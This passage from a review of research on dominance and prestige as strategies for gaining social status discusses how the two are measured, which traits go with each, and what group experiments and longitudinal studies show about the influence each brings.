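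Körner and colleagues suggest that the fit is poor because some items in the Achievement Motivation Scale, such as "People take notice of what I say," describe influence a person already has rather than a desire for it. They also argue that the dominance part mostly measures a desire for influence, authority and leadership, which need not involve coercion.

People who have prestige tend to have genuine self-esteem, while those who want it tend to be more narcissistic. A study that measures the desire for respect but calls its participants "prestigious people" could therefore be wrong about what people with prestige are like.

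Questionnaires can only measure motives that people recognise and admit to. Psychologists have tried to get around this by showing people ambiguous pictures, asking for a story about each, and scoring the stories for themes of power. Scores from one widely used version, the Picture Story Exercise, do not correlate with self-reported power or dominance. Either people are poor judges of their own desire for power or the stories measure something else. The scoring also does not distinguish between dominance and prestige.

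### Asking for names

In small-scale societies, researchers have often replaced questionnaires with one or two questions. Among the Tsimane, for example, one team asked villagers to list "all the important people", and another asked them to judge whether each man was well respected. Such questions are quick to ask and easy to translate, and they draw on what neighbours have seen over many years.

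A single question cannot measure a strategy as well as nine questions can. The Tsimane villagers mostly named officeholders, and Cheng and colleagues note that the researchers who used these questions acknowledged the problem. Lists of names also don't measure differences among the people whom nobody names.

To tell a feared man from a respected one, a researcher has to ask about fear and respect separately. A method used in schools takes a similar approach, asking pupils to name the three classmates they like best and the three they like least. Researchers subtract a child's "least" mentions from the "best" mentions to measure how well liked the child is, and add the two to measure how much the child stands out. A child with six mentions of each kind scores 0 for liking and 12 for standing out, while a child nobody mentions scores 0 for both. Asking only who is "important" is like measuring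 only how much people stand out.

Asking people whom they would go to for advice comes closer to the idea of prestige, but friendship affects the answers. The athletes in the 2010 study agreed much less about whom they would approach for advice than about who was prestigious. Agreement ranged from 0.37 for advice about family to 0.59 for advice about school. Combining seven topics raised it only to 0.61. When only a handful of villagers name advisers, their answers may reflect who their friends are as much as who knows most.

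### Scales that share a name

The word "dominance" means different things in different fields. In biology, it usually means an animal's position after a series of contests. Personality psychologists study an assertive trait, which Körner and colleagues call "agentic dominance" to distinguish it from "coercive dominance", which relies on fear.

| Questionnaire | Sample item or question | What it mainly measures |
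|---|---|---|
| Dominance and Prestige Scales | "Some people are afraid of me" | Coercion, with some desire for control |
| Personality Research Form, dominance part | "I feel confident when directing the activities of others" | Assertiveness |
| California Psychological Inventory, dominance part | "I have a natural talent for influencing people" | Leadership and confidence |
| Couple Dominance Questionnaire | Which partner usually gets their way, for instance about what to eat | Decision-making power |
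| Achievement Motivation Scale, dominance part | "I think I would enjoy having authority over other people" | Desire for authority |

A person who has never threatened anyone could agree with every item here except the first. But someone who read only the studies' titles would conclude that they all concern the same trait.

In *Whither dominance?*, Altschul (2024) argues that many scales named after dominance, assertiveness or leadership measure the same broad trait, a general tendency to take charge. On this view, coercion, prestige and leadership are overlapping parts of that trait, so Altschul calls the coercive part "domineering" and uses "dominance" for the whole trait.

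The content of dominance items matters most for claims that dominant people become leaders. When the items are about leading, such a finding shows little more than that people who like to lead often do, so it is weak evidence that intimidation works.

The dominance scales have a similar problem because some of their items describe aggressive tactics. People who report more aggression on another questionnaire will therefore score higher on dominance almost by definition. In the 2010 study, the correlation between the two was 0.55 when students rated themselves on both, and 0.35 when athletes reported their own aggression and teammates rated their dominance. Using separate raters removes the correlation that comes from one person answering both questionnaires in a similar way, but the items still overlap. A better test would drop the items about aggression and see whether aggressive people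 still frighten others.

### Why dominance and prestige are sometimes related

The correlation between dominance and prestige is usually close to zero. It was 0.03 in students' self-ratings from 2010 and 0.01 in peer ratings from 2013. But Tackett and colleagues found that the desires for dominance and prestige correlated at 0.30 in adolescents and 0.33 in students. Altschul likewise writes that people who want prestige tend to be domineering.

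Part of the explanation is that an ambitious person may want every kind of rank, and so agree with items about both authority and admiration, but whether that person ends up feared, respected, both or neither depends on other people.

The content of the items also matters, as the 2010 results show. Assertiveness correlated with both self-rated dominance (0.46) and self-rated prestige (0.56). If the two strategies had nothing else in common, assertiveness alone would produce a correlation between them of 0.46 × 0.56, or about 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.03, so something else must have lowered it. Aggression is a good candidate because it correlated positively with dominance (0.55) and negatively with prestige (−0.38), which by the same arithmetic gives −0.21. These opposing influences roughly cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero. Among equally assertive students, the correlation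 between dominance and prestige works out at about −0.31.

A dominance scale that measures mostly assertiveness and little aggression should correlate positively with prestige, because aggression is the part of dominance that lowers the correlation. The Achievement Motivation Scale is such a scale. Among the adolescents, its dominance score correlated at 0.65 with a measure of being persuasive and enjoying leadership, and hardly at all with disagreeableness on the main personality questionnaire. Its prestige score correlated at 0.28 with the same leadership measure. If that measure were the only link between the two scores, they would correlate at 0.18 (0.65 × 0.28), which is more than half of the 0.30 that Tackett and colleagues found between the motives.

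The claim that dominance and prestige are independent applies to particular scores, which reflect some behaviors that raise the correlation between the two and others that lower it. Speaking up confidently is likely to raise a person's score on both scales, while speaking up by threatening people is likely to raise the dominance score and lower the prestige score.

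## Which traits predict coercion and which predict earned respect

In 2010, Cheng and colleagues examined how more than twenty traits and abilities, including assertiveness and aggression, relate to dominance and prestige. They first studied students who described themselves, then athletes whose teammates rated them.

### Students describing themselves

The 191 students, 70% of them women, filled in the dominance and prestige scales and questionnaires on aggression, narcissism, self-esteem and how accepted they felt. They also reported their grades and answered a questionnaire on the five broad traits that most psychologists use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness (being hard-working and orderly), neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and bad moods) and openness to experience (curiosity and imagination).

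Students who rated themselves as dominant were less agreeable (r = −0.61), more narcissistic (0.56) and more aggressive (0.55). Those who rated themselves as prestigious felt more accepted (0.59), had higher self-esteem (0.45), were more conscientious (0.39) and had somewhat better grades (0.24).

Narcissists and people with healthy self-esteem both think well of themselves, so scores for the two traits overlap. To separate them, Cheng and colleagues removed from each score the part that the other could predict. The remaining narcissism score measured a sense of superiority beyond ordinary self-regard, and the remaining self-esteem score measured a good opinion of oneself without arrogance. Dominant students scored high on this narcissism measure and slightly below average on the self-esteem one.

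Extraversion also has two parts, assertiveness and enthusiasm. Assertiveness correlated positively with both dominance and prestige. Enthusiasm, which includes friendliness, correlated with prestige at 0.45, but its correlation with dominance, −0.11, was too small to distinguish from zero.

All these numbers come from students who rated both their own status and their own traits. A student who likes to make a good impression will claim to be respected, popular, diligent and calm, and this alone would connect prestige with every desirable trait. Similarly, a student willing to admit that people fear them may also be willing to admit to losing their temper.

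### Athletes rated by their teammates

The second study avoids much of this problem. The 91 male athletes described their own personalities, but teammates rated their dominance and prestige, so an athlete who flattered himself could not raise both sets of scores.

| Self-reported trait | Dominance, students | Dominance, athletes | Prestige, students | Prestige, athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.61 | −0.39 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
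| Aggression | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.38 | 0.03 |
| Narcissism | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Social acceptance | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Self-esteem | −0.16 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.15 | −0.13 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.39 | −0.15 |
| Openness | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Grades | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

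With 91 people, a correlation has to be about 0.21 or larger, in either direction, to be statistically significant.

The main findings about dominance also held among the athletes. Teammates saw disagreeable, aggressive and narcissistic athletes as more dominant, although all three links were weaker than among the students. The drop was largest for narcissism, which accounted for about 31% of the differences in dominance among the students but only about 5% among the athletes.

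When teammates rated prestige, its links with acceptance, self-esteem and conscientiousness remained but were roughly half as strong as in the self-ratings. The link with grades was nearly as strong but no longer significant in the smaller sample. Extraversion and openness, which had correlated strongly with self-rated prestige, had little relation to teammates' ratings.

The most surprising difference between the two studies was in aggression. In the first, more aggressive students thought others respected them less, with a correlation of −0.38. In the second, the correlation was roughly zero, so teammates respected aggressive athletes as much as anyone else. That difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps students who describe themselves as hostile also underrate how much others respect them, or perhaps sports teams don't mind aggression. We can't tell which explanation is right, because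 the second study changed the sex of the participants, the kind of group and the personality questionnaire as well as the raters.

Teammates also rated more dominant athletes as less cooperative (a correlation of −0.54), less ethical (−0.41) and less helpful (−0.38). They rated more prestigious athletes as more cooperative (0.33), ethical (0.26) and helpful (0.39). They rated both as better leaders, though the correlation was stronger for prestige (0.73) than for dominance (0.40).

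These figures are less trustworthy than the ones in the table, because both ratings in each correlation came from the same teammates. Someone who admires a teammate will tend to credit him with other good qualities too. When athletes rated their own warmth, the prestigious ones scored no higher than the rest (0.05). The evidence that dominant people are unkind is therefore stronger than the evidence that prestigious people are kind, because the athletes' own answers and their teammates' ratings agree only about dominant people.

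Cheng and colleagues had predicted only a weak link between prestige and agreeableness. Learners have to be pleasant to the expert, who does not have to be especially pleasant in return, and someone who agrees with everybody is a poor source of information.

### Two kinds of pride

Traits describe people over years, but a person also has to choose how to act in a particular argument or meeting. Working out each time whether threats or expertise would work better is slow and error-prone. Cheng and colleagues therefore proposed that the emotion of pride guides much of this choice automatically.

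The proposal drew on earlier research by Tracy and Robins, who divided pride into two kinds. Authentic pride is a feeling of achievement, which their questionnaire measures with words such as "accomplished", "productive" and "confident". Hubristic pride is a feeling of superiority, measured with words such as "arrogant", "smug" and "stuck-up". It holds that feeling superior prepares a person to intimidate others, while feeling accomplished rewards effort, which leads to more skill and so to more respect.

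The students' answers fitted this well. Hubristic pride correlated with dominance at 0.48, and authentic pride with prestige at 0.51. Authentic pride also correlated weakly with dominance, at 0.19, and hubristic pride with prestige, at −0.17. Among the athletes, the two predicted links remained when teammates rated dominance and prestige, but the two weak ones disappeared.

The predicted links have also replicated in Hungary. *Pride and Social Status* (Bolló, Bőthe and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 552 and 509 people online and found that authentic pride correlated with prestige (0.59 and 0.52) and hubristic pride with dominance (0.44 and 0.41). But it used a dominance scale cut to three items, about enjoying control, enjoying authority and not minding giving orders. None of these items is about fear, so the results connect hubristic pride with wanting to be in charge rather than with intimidating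 people.

A more basic dispute is whether the hubristic scale measures pride at all. Critics point out that people use "snobbish" and "stuck-up" about others, and that someone who says the words fit them may be reporting a bad reputation rather than a feeling. Tracy and her collaborators reply that people must recognise these words as describing pride, since the words came from ordinary people's descriptions of it.

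In *How do laypersons interpret the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales?*, Dickens, Murphy and Duong (2026) tested this reply on 509 native English speakers. They showed one group both scales and asked what each measured. Only about 2% mentioned pride for either scale. For the authentic scale, 84% gave a positive answer, most often self-esteem or success. For the hubristic scale, 56% gave a negative answer, such as selfishness, narcissism or bad character in general.

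Another group tried to remember a time when they had felt "successful, accomplished, and confident" and a time when they had felt "pompous, conceited, and arrogant". About 93% could recall the first, but only 35% could recall the second. Among those who recalled feeling pompous, about 70% said they had also been proud of their work or talents, but 40% said they had felt bad, sad or upset, and only about half described any kind of success.

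Two of the three researchers had criticised the scale before, and the team did not register its analyses in advance. They also told the first group that the scales were "personality measures", which may have discouraged people from naming an emotion. That would help explain why so few mentioned pride, even for the authentic scale. Still, the results seriously weaken the defence that ordinary people see the hubristic scale as a measure of pride. Some do, but others think of shame, bad character or what people say behind their backs.

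Scores on the hubristic pride scale correlate with dominance, but how to interpret the correlation depends on what the scale measures. If high scorers feel superior, the feeling may help them intimidate people. If they are reporting their reputation, the correlation may show only that people who intimidate others know they come across as arrogant.

Research on posture supports the link between authentic pride and prestige better than the link between hubristic pride and dominance. In experiments that Tracy and Witkower describe, people who stood to win money were more likely to copy trivia answers from a group member who displayed pride than from one who looked neutral, ashamed or happy. In a separate group task, participants who held the typical proud posture seemed more prestigious and had more influence over decisions, but the posture did not make them seem dominant. Observers cannot distinguish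 the two kinds of pride by posture alone, so there is no sign of a separate hubristic display that frightens people into submission.

### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy

Later researchers have studied narcissism together with Machiavellianism (cynicism and manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and recklessness). Psychologists call these three traits the dark triad, and Maner's 2017 review associates all of them with dominance.

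Some traits distinguish dominance from prestige better than others. Tackett and colleagues cite a study of adults by Blötner and others, in which people who rated themselves as dominant scored higher on psychopathy and sadism than those who rated themselves as prestigious. Narcissism and Machiavellianism were associated with both strategies. Altschul also reports that Machiavellianism was linked to both, strongly to domineering behaviour and more weakly to prestige, but not to leadership.

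Altschul also gives a correlation of 0.5 between narcissism and dominance in the broad sense of taking charge. One of the three parts of narcissism is a taste for leadership and authority, so the questionnaires for both traits include items about authority and will correlate even if neither identifies people who use threats. The athletes' figure of 0.22 is therefore a better guide to how far narcissism predicts being feared.

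People with dark traits also want respect. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) surveyed 591 adults about their desire for status (respect and admiration) and for inclusion (being liked and accepted). People who want one often want the other, so they examined each desire while holding the other constant. People high in dark traits generally wanted status, believed they had it and said they behaved assertively. They generally did not want inclusion, did not feel included and did not describe themselves as friendly.

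These links came mainly from the assertive and antagonistic parts of the dark traits rather than from impulsiveness. The results also complicate the earlier finding that cynical people want dominance but care no more than others about prestige. Cynicism is part of Machiavellianism, yet people high in Machiavellianism did want admiration once Mahadevan and Jordan accounted for how little they wanted to be liked.

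According to Maner, people who pursue prestige, by contrast, tend to have a strong need for affiliation, meaning close and friendly relationships, and to watch carefully how they come across. They also fear negative evaluation, even though the prestigious students and athletes had high self-esteem. This is probably because people who are still seeking respect have more reason to worry about what others think than people who already have it.

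Someone who wants admiration but does not care about being liked has less to lose by using threats than someone who wants both, because people tend to dislike those who intimidate them. This may be why concern for relationships distinguishes the two strategies better than ambition does.

### What adolescents want

If that is right, people who want authority and people who want respect should be similarly driven but differ in how much they care about others. Tackett and colleagues' study of adolescents and university students gives some support for this, although its scales barely cover coercion.

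Both motives were associated with extraversion (0.54 for dominance and 0.31 for prestige) and conscientiousness (0.23 and 0.22). The students' results were almost the same (0.58 and 0.33 for extraversion, 0.27 and 0.21 for conscientiousness). Tackett and colleagues suggest that these shared traits reflect a general wish to lead.

The two motives differed mostly in traits that concern how people relate to others. On one personality questionnaire, agreeableness correlated at −0.07 with the dominance motive and 0.20 with the prestige motive. On a second, the figures were −0.18 and 0.05, so the gap was about 0.25 on both. Adolescents who wanted respect were also less likely to lack empathy, while those who wanted authority were more domineering and self-centred. The paper reports the link between prestige and lack of empathy as both −0.18 and −0.30, and the link between dominance and self-centredness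 as both 0.22 and 0.38, so the sizes of these two links are uncertain.

Tackett and colleagues had registered 24 predictions for each motive in advance, based on theory and on research with adults. For each motive, 21 of the predictions matched the direction of the results. The prediction that adolescents who wanted dominance would be noticeably disagreeable clearly failed on the main questionnaire.

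Compared with the 2010 results, this failure suggests that the correlation depends on how dominance is measured. Disagreeableness correlated with dominance at 0.61 when students answered questions about fear and aggressive tactics, at 0.39 when teammates rated them on similar items, and at 0.07 when adolescents answered questions about whether they would enjoy authority. Being unpleasant is much more closely related to being willing to frighten people to gain authority than to wanting authority.

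### Size, hormones, sex and age

Physical size should help people who use threats, since it raises their chance of winning a fight. Cheng and colleagues report that Tsimane villagers in Bolivia ranked bigger men as more dominant, and ranked better hunters, more generous men and men with more allies as more prestigious. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside universities, but it covers only one society and relies on rankings on simple questions.

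Chen Zeng and colleagues point out that traits that help a person dominate can also benefit others, and so bring prestige. A large man can frighten his neighbours, but he can also protect them and may earn their respect by doing so.

The evidence linking testosterone to dominance is weaker than the hormone's reputation suggests. In 2016, Maner and Case described testosterone as the physiological basis of dominance, citing research that links it to aggression, competitiveness and high rank. Maner's 2017 review was more cautious because few human studies had separated dominance from prestige. A 2007 study of men by Johnson and colleagues did separate them, and found that testosterone was uncorrelated with dominance and negatively correlated with prestige. Another study found that testosterone was associated with the use of dominance but not with people's actual rank.

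An early experiment reported that people who held expansive "power poses" had more testosterone afterwards, but Tracy and Witkower write that repeated attempts to reproduce this mostly failed. Posing does reliably make people say they feel more powerful, by a small to moderate amount.

It is unsettled whether men and women differ in their use of dominance and prestige. Maner notes that several studies found little difference between the sexes in either strategy, while a large evolutionary literature suggests that men tend more towards dominance. Tracy and Witkower conclude that both sexes use both strategies and that both work for each sex, which could be true even if one sex uses dominance more often. Dominance was linked to the same core traits (disagreeableness, aggression and narcissism) in a mostly female sample of students and an all-male sample of athletes, so this profile is probably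 not limited to men.

There is even less evidence on age. Tackett and colleagues studied adolescents who were about 15 on average and students who were about 19, and the two motives were associated with much the same traits in both groups. This suggests that the motives take shape before adulthood. Researchers would have to follow the same people for decades to learn whether they come to rely more on prestige as they gain experience.

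### Whether ability leads people to prestige

In most of the evidence, able people are more respected than others but not clearly less feared. Ability might be expected to draw people away from coercion, because skilled people have more to gain from prestige than unskilled people do.

Among the athletes, teammates' ratings of athletic ability correlated at 0.57 with prestige and 0.29 with dominance. Their ratings of intellectual ability correlated at 0.37 with prestige and −0.06 with dominance. Neither correlation with dominance is clearly negative, which suggests that ability does not make people give up coercion.

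Abler people lean slightly towards prestige, mainly because they have more prestige rather than less dominance. To measure this, we can put both scores on the same scale and subtract each person's dominance from their prestige. Because the two scores are nearly uncorrelated, the correlation between ability and this gap is about the difference between ability's correlations with prestige and with dominance, divided by √2. For athletic ability that is (0.57 − 0.29)/1.41, or about 0.2. It is also about 0.2 for the athletes' grades, and about 0.1 for the students' grades.

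Feeling inadequate may matter more than actual ability. Maner cites Fast and Chen's research on bosses who feel inadequate as evidence that people often turn to dominance when they think they lack the skills to lead in other ways. If so, a competent person who feels like a fraud could be more coercive than a confident but incompetent one.

Skill also takes time to acquire, so patience may help to explain who pursues prestige. Maner and Hasty (2023), in *Life History Strategies, Prestige, and Dominance*, tested this in four studies. They found that people who planned for the long term, as measured by statements such as "I often make plans in advance", tended to seek prestige. They had expected people with unpredictable childhoods to focus on the short term and so favour dominance, which can bring status quickly. They found some sign that such people were more dominant, but little direct evidence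 that short-term thinking was the reason.

The result about planning is believable but not very new. Someone who makes plans and persists with problems is conscientious by most definitions, and both 2010 studies had already linked conscientiousness to prestige. The theory behind the research, which sorts people into "fast" and "slow" ways of life, is controversial when applied to differences between individuals.

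### Traits as causes and as results

Cheng and colleagues warn that the influence behind these correlations may run both ways. A disagreeable person may become a bully and a conscientious one may become an expert, but the way people seek status may also change their personality. Someone who tries intimidation and finds that it works may become more aggressive, and someone who succeeds at a skill that others value may become more confident and hard-working.

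If two boys are equally short-tempered but one is large for his age, other children may give the large boy what he wants when he loses his temper and hit the small one when he loses his. Ten years later, the large boy may be the more aggressive of the two, because his size made his outbursts successful and that success encouraged him to continue. A researcher who met them only then would find that aggression goes with dominance, and might wrongly conclude that the large boy's temper had made him dominant.

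Several theories describe feedback between status and personality. Mahadevan and Jordan draw on one in which narcissism tracks status. Gaining status raises a person's narcissism, which makes them more assertive, while losing status lowers it, which makes them more willing to give way. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro (2023), in *The evolution of personality disorders*, suggest that reaching high rank can set off a loop in which dominant and narcissistic traits strengthen each other. Chen Zeng and colleagues add that formal authority tends to bring out dominance. A manager's arrogance may therefore have led to their promotion or resulted from it.

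Bolló and colleagues found some direct evidence that status can change how people expect to feel. They asked 276 Hungarians to imagine presenting excellent results at work, and randomly varied whether colleagues in the scenario admired them and whether they were well off and highly educated. On a five-point scale, people who imagined being admired expected more authentic pride (3.80 against 3.27) but no more hubristic pride. Those who imagined being well off and highly educated expected more of both (1.70 against 1.21 for hubristic pride). Random assignment means that the imagined status caused these differences, but people may not feel what they expect to feel.

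Some of these traits are more likely than others to be results of status rather than causes. Prestige plausibly raises social acceptance and self-esteem, since people seek out those they respect and most people feel better about themselves when others seek them out. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are usually more stable, so they are more likely to be causes, though years of success or failure could still change them. Adult height is the least likely to be a result, because frightening people does not change it.

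Neither of the 2010 studies can separate these possibilities. The students answered everything in one sitting, and the athletes described their personalities after at least four months on the team, when their teammates had already come to fear or respect them. A better test would measure people's traits before they join a group, follow their dominance and prestige as the group settles, and then measure the traits again. If disagreeable newcomers became feared, the trait would have come first. If members became more disagreeable after others began to fear them, at least part of the correlation would result from their success.

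## How much influence each strategy brings in groups and careers

In their 2013 experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested how well each strategy works by checking whose opinions a group's decision ended up matching. Later researchers followed student teams for a semester and graduates for about 14 years.

### Twenty minutes on the moon

The experiment put 191 students who had never met into 18 male and 18 female groups of four to six. Each student first privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks, signal flares and a heating unit, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and every member would earn an extra $5 if the ranking scored well against an answer key. Afterwards, members rated one another's dominance, prestige, influence and likability. Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses also rated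 everyone from video.

Cheng and colleagues did not want to rely on ratings alone, so they also compared each person's private ranking with the group's final one:

behavioural influence = −(sum over all items of |private rank − group rank|)

Suppose there were only three items, and the group ranked oxygen first, flares second and the heating unit third. A member who had privately ranked oxygen first, the heating unit second and flares third would be off by 0, 1 and 1 places, and would score −2. A member who had privately ranked the items in the reverse of the group's order would be off by 2, 0 and 2 places, and would score −4. A member whose private ranking matched the group's would score 0, the highest possible. With all 15 items, the average score was −38, or about 2.5 places off per item. Two random rankings of 15 items would differ by a total of about 75 places on average.

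This score mixes influence with agreement. A silent member who already agreed with the group gets a high score, while a persuasive member who moved the group halfway towards their unusual opinion gets a low one.

| Measure | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by video observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
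| Behavioural influence | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Likability, rated by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Likability, rated by video observers | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige were each associated with more influence on all three measures, even with the other held constant. This fits the two-strategy model and counts against both the competence and the conflict accounts. Members saw more dominant people as more influential in 35 of the 36 groups, and more prestigious people as more influential in 31, with no notable difference between men and women. For people high in both, the two effects simply added together.

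Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84% of the differences in how influential members seemed to one another, but only 12% of the differences in behavioural influence. A member who was one point more dominant than the rest of the group, on a seven-point scale, had a private ranking that was closer to the final one by a total of about 3.9 places across 15 items. For prestige the total was 4.1 places. Either is about a quarter of a place per item. With a sample this size, the true value behind a correlation of 0.17 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.3.

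Cheng and colleagues suggest that behavioural influence was harder to achieve because people resist overturning a decision they have already made. The score was also crude, which probably weakened the correlations. The ratings, however, may exaggerate influence. The same members rated dominance, prestige and influence in one sitting, and the questions overlap, since a person who likes control will often be the one who "led the task". The video observers were a separate set of raters, which avoids the first problem, but a bossy manner can look influential to them even if it changes no one's mind.

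Members' ratings of influence correlated at only 0.22 with behavioural influence. Someone could seem to everybody to have led the discussion even though the final ranking stayed close to a quieter member's original view. When observers' ratings of who was "bossy and pushy" replaced members' ratings of dominance, the correlation with behavioural influence fell to 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation for observers' ratings of who was "respected" was only slightly higher, at 0.13. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that both strategies make people look like leaders, but weaker evidence that either helps them sway the group's decision.

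Prestigious members were well liked and dominant ones were not, but popularity does not explain the influence of either. Likability had no relation to behavioural influence (0.02), and both strategies were still associated with influence among equally liked people. A person can annoy everyone without consequence in a group that disbands after 20 minutes, but the same behaviour might have serious consequences in a group whose members have to keep working together.

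### Who gets looked at

Cheng and colleagues measured attention as another sign of rank. They fitted 59 other students with an eye tracker and showed each six 20-second clips of three people from one of the moon groups. They asked the viewers to imagine being in the room and to think about whom they would like to work with. Afterwards the viewers rated the three people on the same scales the group members had used.

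Viewers looked longer at people they found dominant and at people they found prestigious. Over two minutes of video, they looked about 1.6 seconds longer for each additional point of dominance and about 1.9 seconds longer for each additional point of prestige, after adjusting for how much each person spoke and where they sat. By comparison, they looked about 6 seconds longer at people sitting in the middle.

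Dominance had a much stronger link with attention (β = 0.56) than prestige did (0.24) before the researchers controlled for speaking time and seating. Afterwards the two were about equal, at 0.18 and 0.16. Speaking time correlated at 0.68 with dominance and only 0.35 with prestige, so dominant people probably received much of their attention because they talked a lot. Cheng and colleagues reply that talking is part of how both strategies work, since dominant people seize the floor and others invite prestigious people to speak. If so, controlling for speaking time makes the test too strict. That is a fair point, but it leaves us unable to tell whether viewers watched dominant people because they were intimidating or because they were speaking.

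Attention is also a loose measure of rank, because people watch threats in order to avoid them. The researchers deliberately chose groups whose members differed a lot, with the most dominant person in each set of clips averaging 4.8 on the scale and the least dominant 2.0. Attention in an ordinary group may therefore depend less on either strategy. More strikingly, the viewers quickly recognised both strategies. Across the 12 people in the clips, their ratings correlated with the group members' ratings at 0.79 for dominance and 0.66 for prestige.

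The twenty-minute discussions among strangers show that both reputations form quickly and that both can go with influence in the same group, but not that intimidation caused the influence. Nobody assigned students to be dominant, and members gave their ratings after the discussion, so they may have found someone intimidating because that person had just got their way. The setting also differed from most real groups. The students had little to fear from one another, which should make dominance look weaker than it is elsewhere, but they also had no time to compare notes about an overbearing member or find out who was knowledgeable, which should make it look stronger.

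### From the second week to the sixteenth

*On the dynamics of social hierarchy* (Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the early pattern lasts. The study followed 263 students at a North American university who were randomly assigned to 66 groups of three to five. Each group spent four hours a week on a project worth 30% of the course grade, so members had reason to care who was in charge. They rated one another's dominance, prestige and rank in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16. The rank score combined questions about influence, such as whether a person led the group, with questions about whether they seemed assertive and self-confident.

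The week 2 results were much like those of the moon experiment. With the other strategy held constant, rank correlated at 0.32 with prestige and 0.20 with dominance.

The two strategies then diverged. Redhead and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether a change in a person's prestige or dominance leads to a later change in that person's rank. The estimated effect was 0.33 for prestige (plausible range 0.05 to 0.66) and 0.12 for dominance (−0.09 to 0.38). Over the whole semester, members with higher average prestige also had much higher average rank (a correlation of 0.78), while average dominance had almost no relation to average rank (−0.02).

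It is unclear from Redhead and colleagues' study whether dominance keeps a person's rank high over time. They call the result "inconclusive" when they report it, but they conclude that only prestige has this effect. The plausible range for dominance includes 0.33, the estimate for prestige, so dominance might work just as well over time without the study detecting it. The ratings of dominance also contained more measurement error, which makes an effect harder to detect.

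The evidence that rank affects prestige was much clearer. Members who rose in rank later gained prestige, with an estimated effect of 1.10 (range 0.66 to 1.58), larger than the effect of prestige on rank. Someone who takes the lead in the second week, for whatever reason, may seem more talented by the tenth. When a study measures an established group only once and finds that respected people have influence, some of the respect will have come from the influence. Rising in rank had no clear effect on how dominant a person seemed.

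Dominance might lose its effect as group members get to know each other. Redhead and colleagues suggest that people who have just met cannot yet gossip about a domineering member or act together against one. At first, members also have little to judge each other by except how confident they sound, but after a few weeks they know who did the work.

Other research is divided on how these benefits change over time. *Personality predictors of social status attainment* (Grosz, Leckelt and Back, 2020) concludes that narcissistic people tend to gain status at first but lose this advantage after several meetings. *Achieving Social Influence Across Gender and Time* (Kakkar, 2024) studied 188 Twitter users who rated their own dominance and prestige, and counted how often others retweeted them. *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that,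 in Kakkar's study, the benefit of dominance declined over time for both sexes while the benefit of prestige grew. Dominance brought men more retweets but women fewer, and prestige helped women more than men. The moon experiment had found no such difference between the sexes, perhaps because its groups contained only men or only women. Twitter users can rarely make their followers afraid, though, so Kakkar's results probably reflect the effects of a forceful manner more than those of coercion.

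However, MacClanahan, Maner and Cheng studied MBA students and concluded in *Two Ways to Stay at the Top* (2022) that both strategies help people gain and keep rank. Two studies of established groups also fit this view, since dominance was still associated with influence in the Cornish clubs and with leadership ratings among the athletes.

Dominance may last when something other than first impressions supports it, which would reconcile these findings. Redhead and colleagues list possible supports such as a formal position, a group too large and divided to resist, or an enemy outside the group. The student groups they studied had no appointed leaders and at most five members, so a domineering student had little other support once the others stopped being impressed.

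### Fourteen years of working life

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, measured people's personality at university and their power about 14 years later. Most participants had not yet started their careers at the first measurement, so a powerful job could not have shaped their answers, a possibility that most research on personality and rank leaves open. The researchers also registered their analysis plans in advance.

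In Study 1, undergraduates and MBA students at three American universities filled in personality questionnaires between 1999 and 2008. In 2018 the researchers emailed 1,558 of them, and 506 (32.5%) replied. The researchers excluded people who were at home with children, still studying or working in very small organisations, which left 457. These people reported how much influence they had over important decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in their organisation's hierarchy. The researchers combined the three into one power score.

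Study 2 repeated the test with 214 other graduates and added ratings from 540 of their co-workers. Two to four co-workers rated each participant.

| Trait at university | Link with later power, Study 1 (β) | Link with later power, Study 2 (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Disagreeableness | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

The brackets give the plausible range for each estimate. Extraverted students had more power 14 years later, and disagreeable students had neither more nor less than others. Pooling the two studies gives an estimate for disagreeableness of about 0.04, with a range from roughly −0.04 to 0.11. A small advantage is therefore possible, but not one as large as extraversion's.

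Anderson and colleagues looked for groups in which being disagreeable helped people gain power and found none. The result was much the same for men and women, in large and small organisations, and for people who changed jobs often or seldom. Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones. People who described their workplace as harsh and selfish had less power on average. Disagreeable people seemed to do relatively better in such workplaces in Study 1, but this slight effect could have been due to chance and almost disappeared in Study 2.

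People who replied had much the same personalities as those who did not, which makes the low response rate less worrying. But the study would still miss a real advantage if disagreeable people who had risen to the top were too busy to reply, while those in ordinary jobs had time. Self-reported power in Study 1 is a smaller concern. In Study 2, people's ratings of their own power correlated with their co-workers' ratings at 0.67 for power in the department and 0.55 for power in the whole organisation, and people did not rate themselves higher than their co-workers did.

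### Why nastiness made no difference

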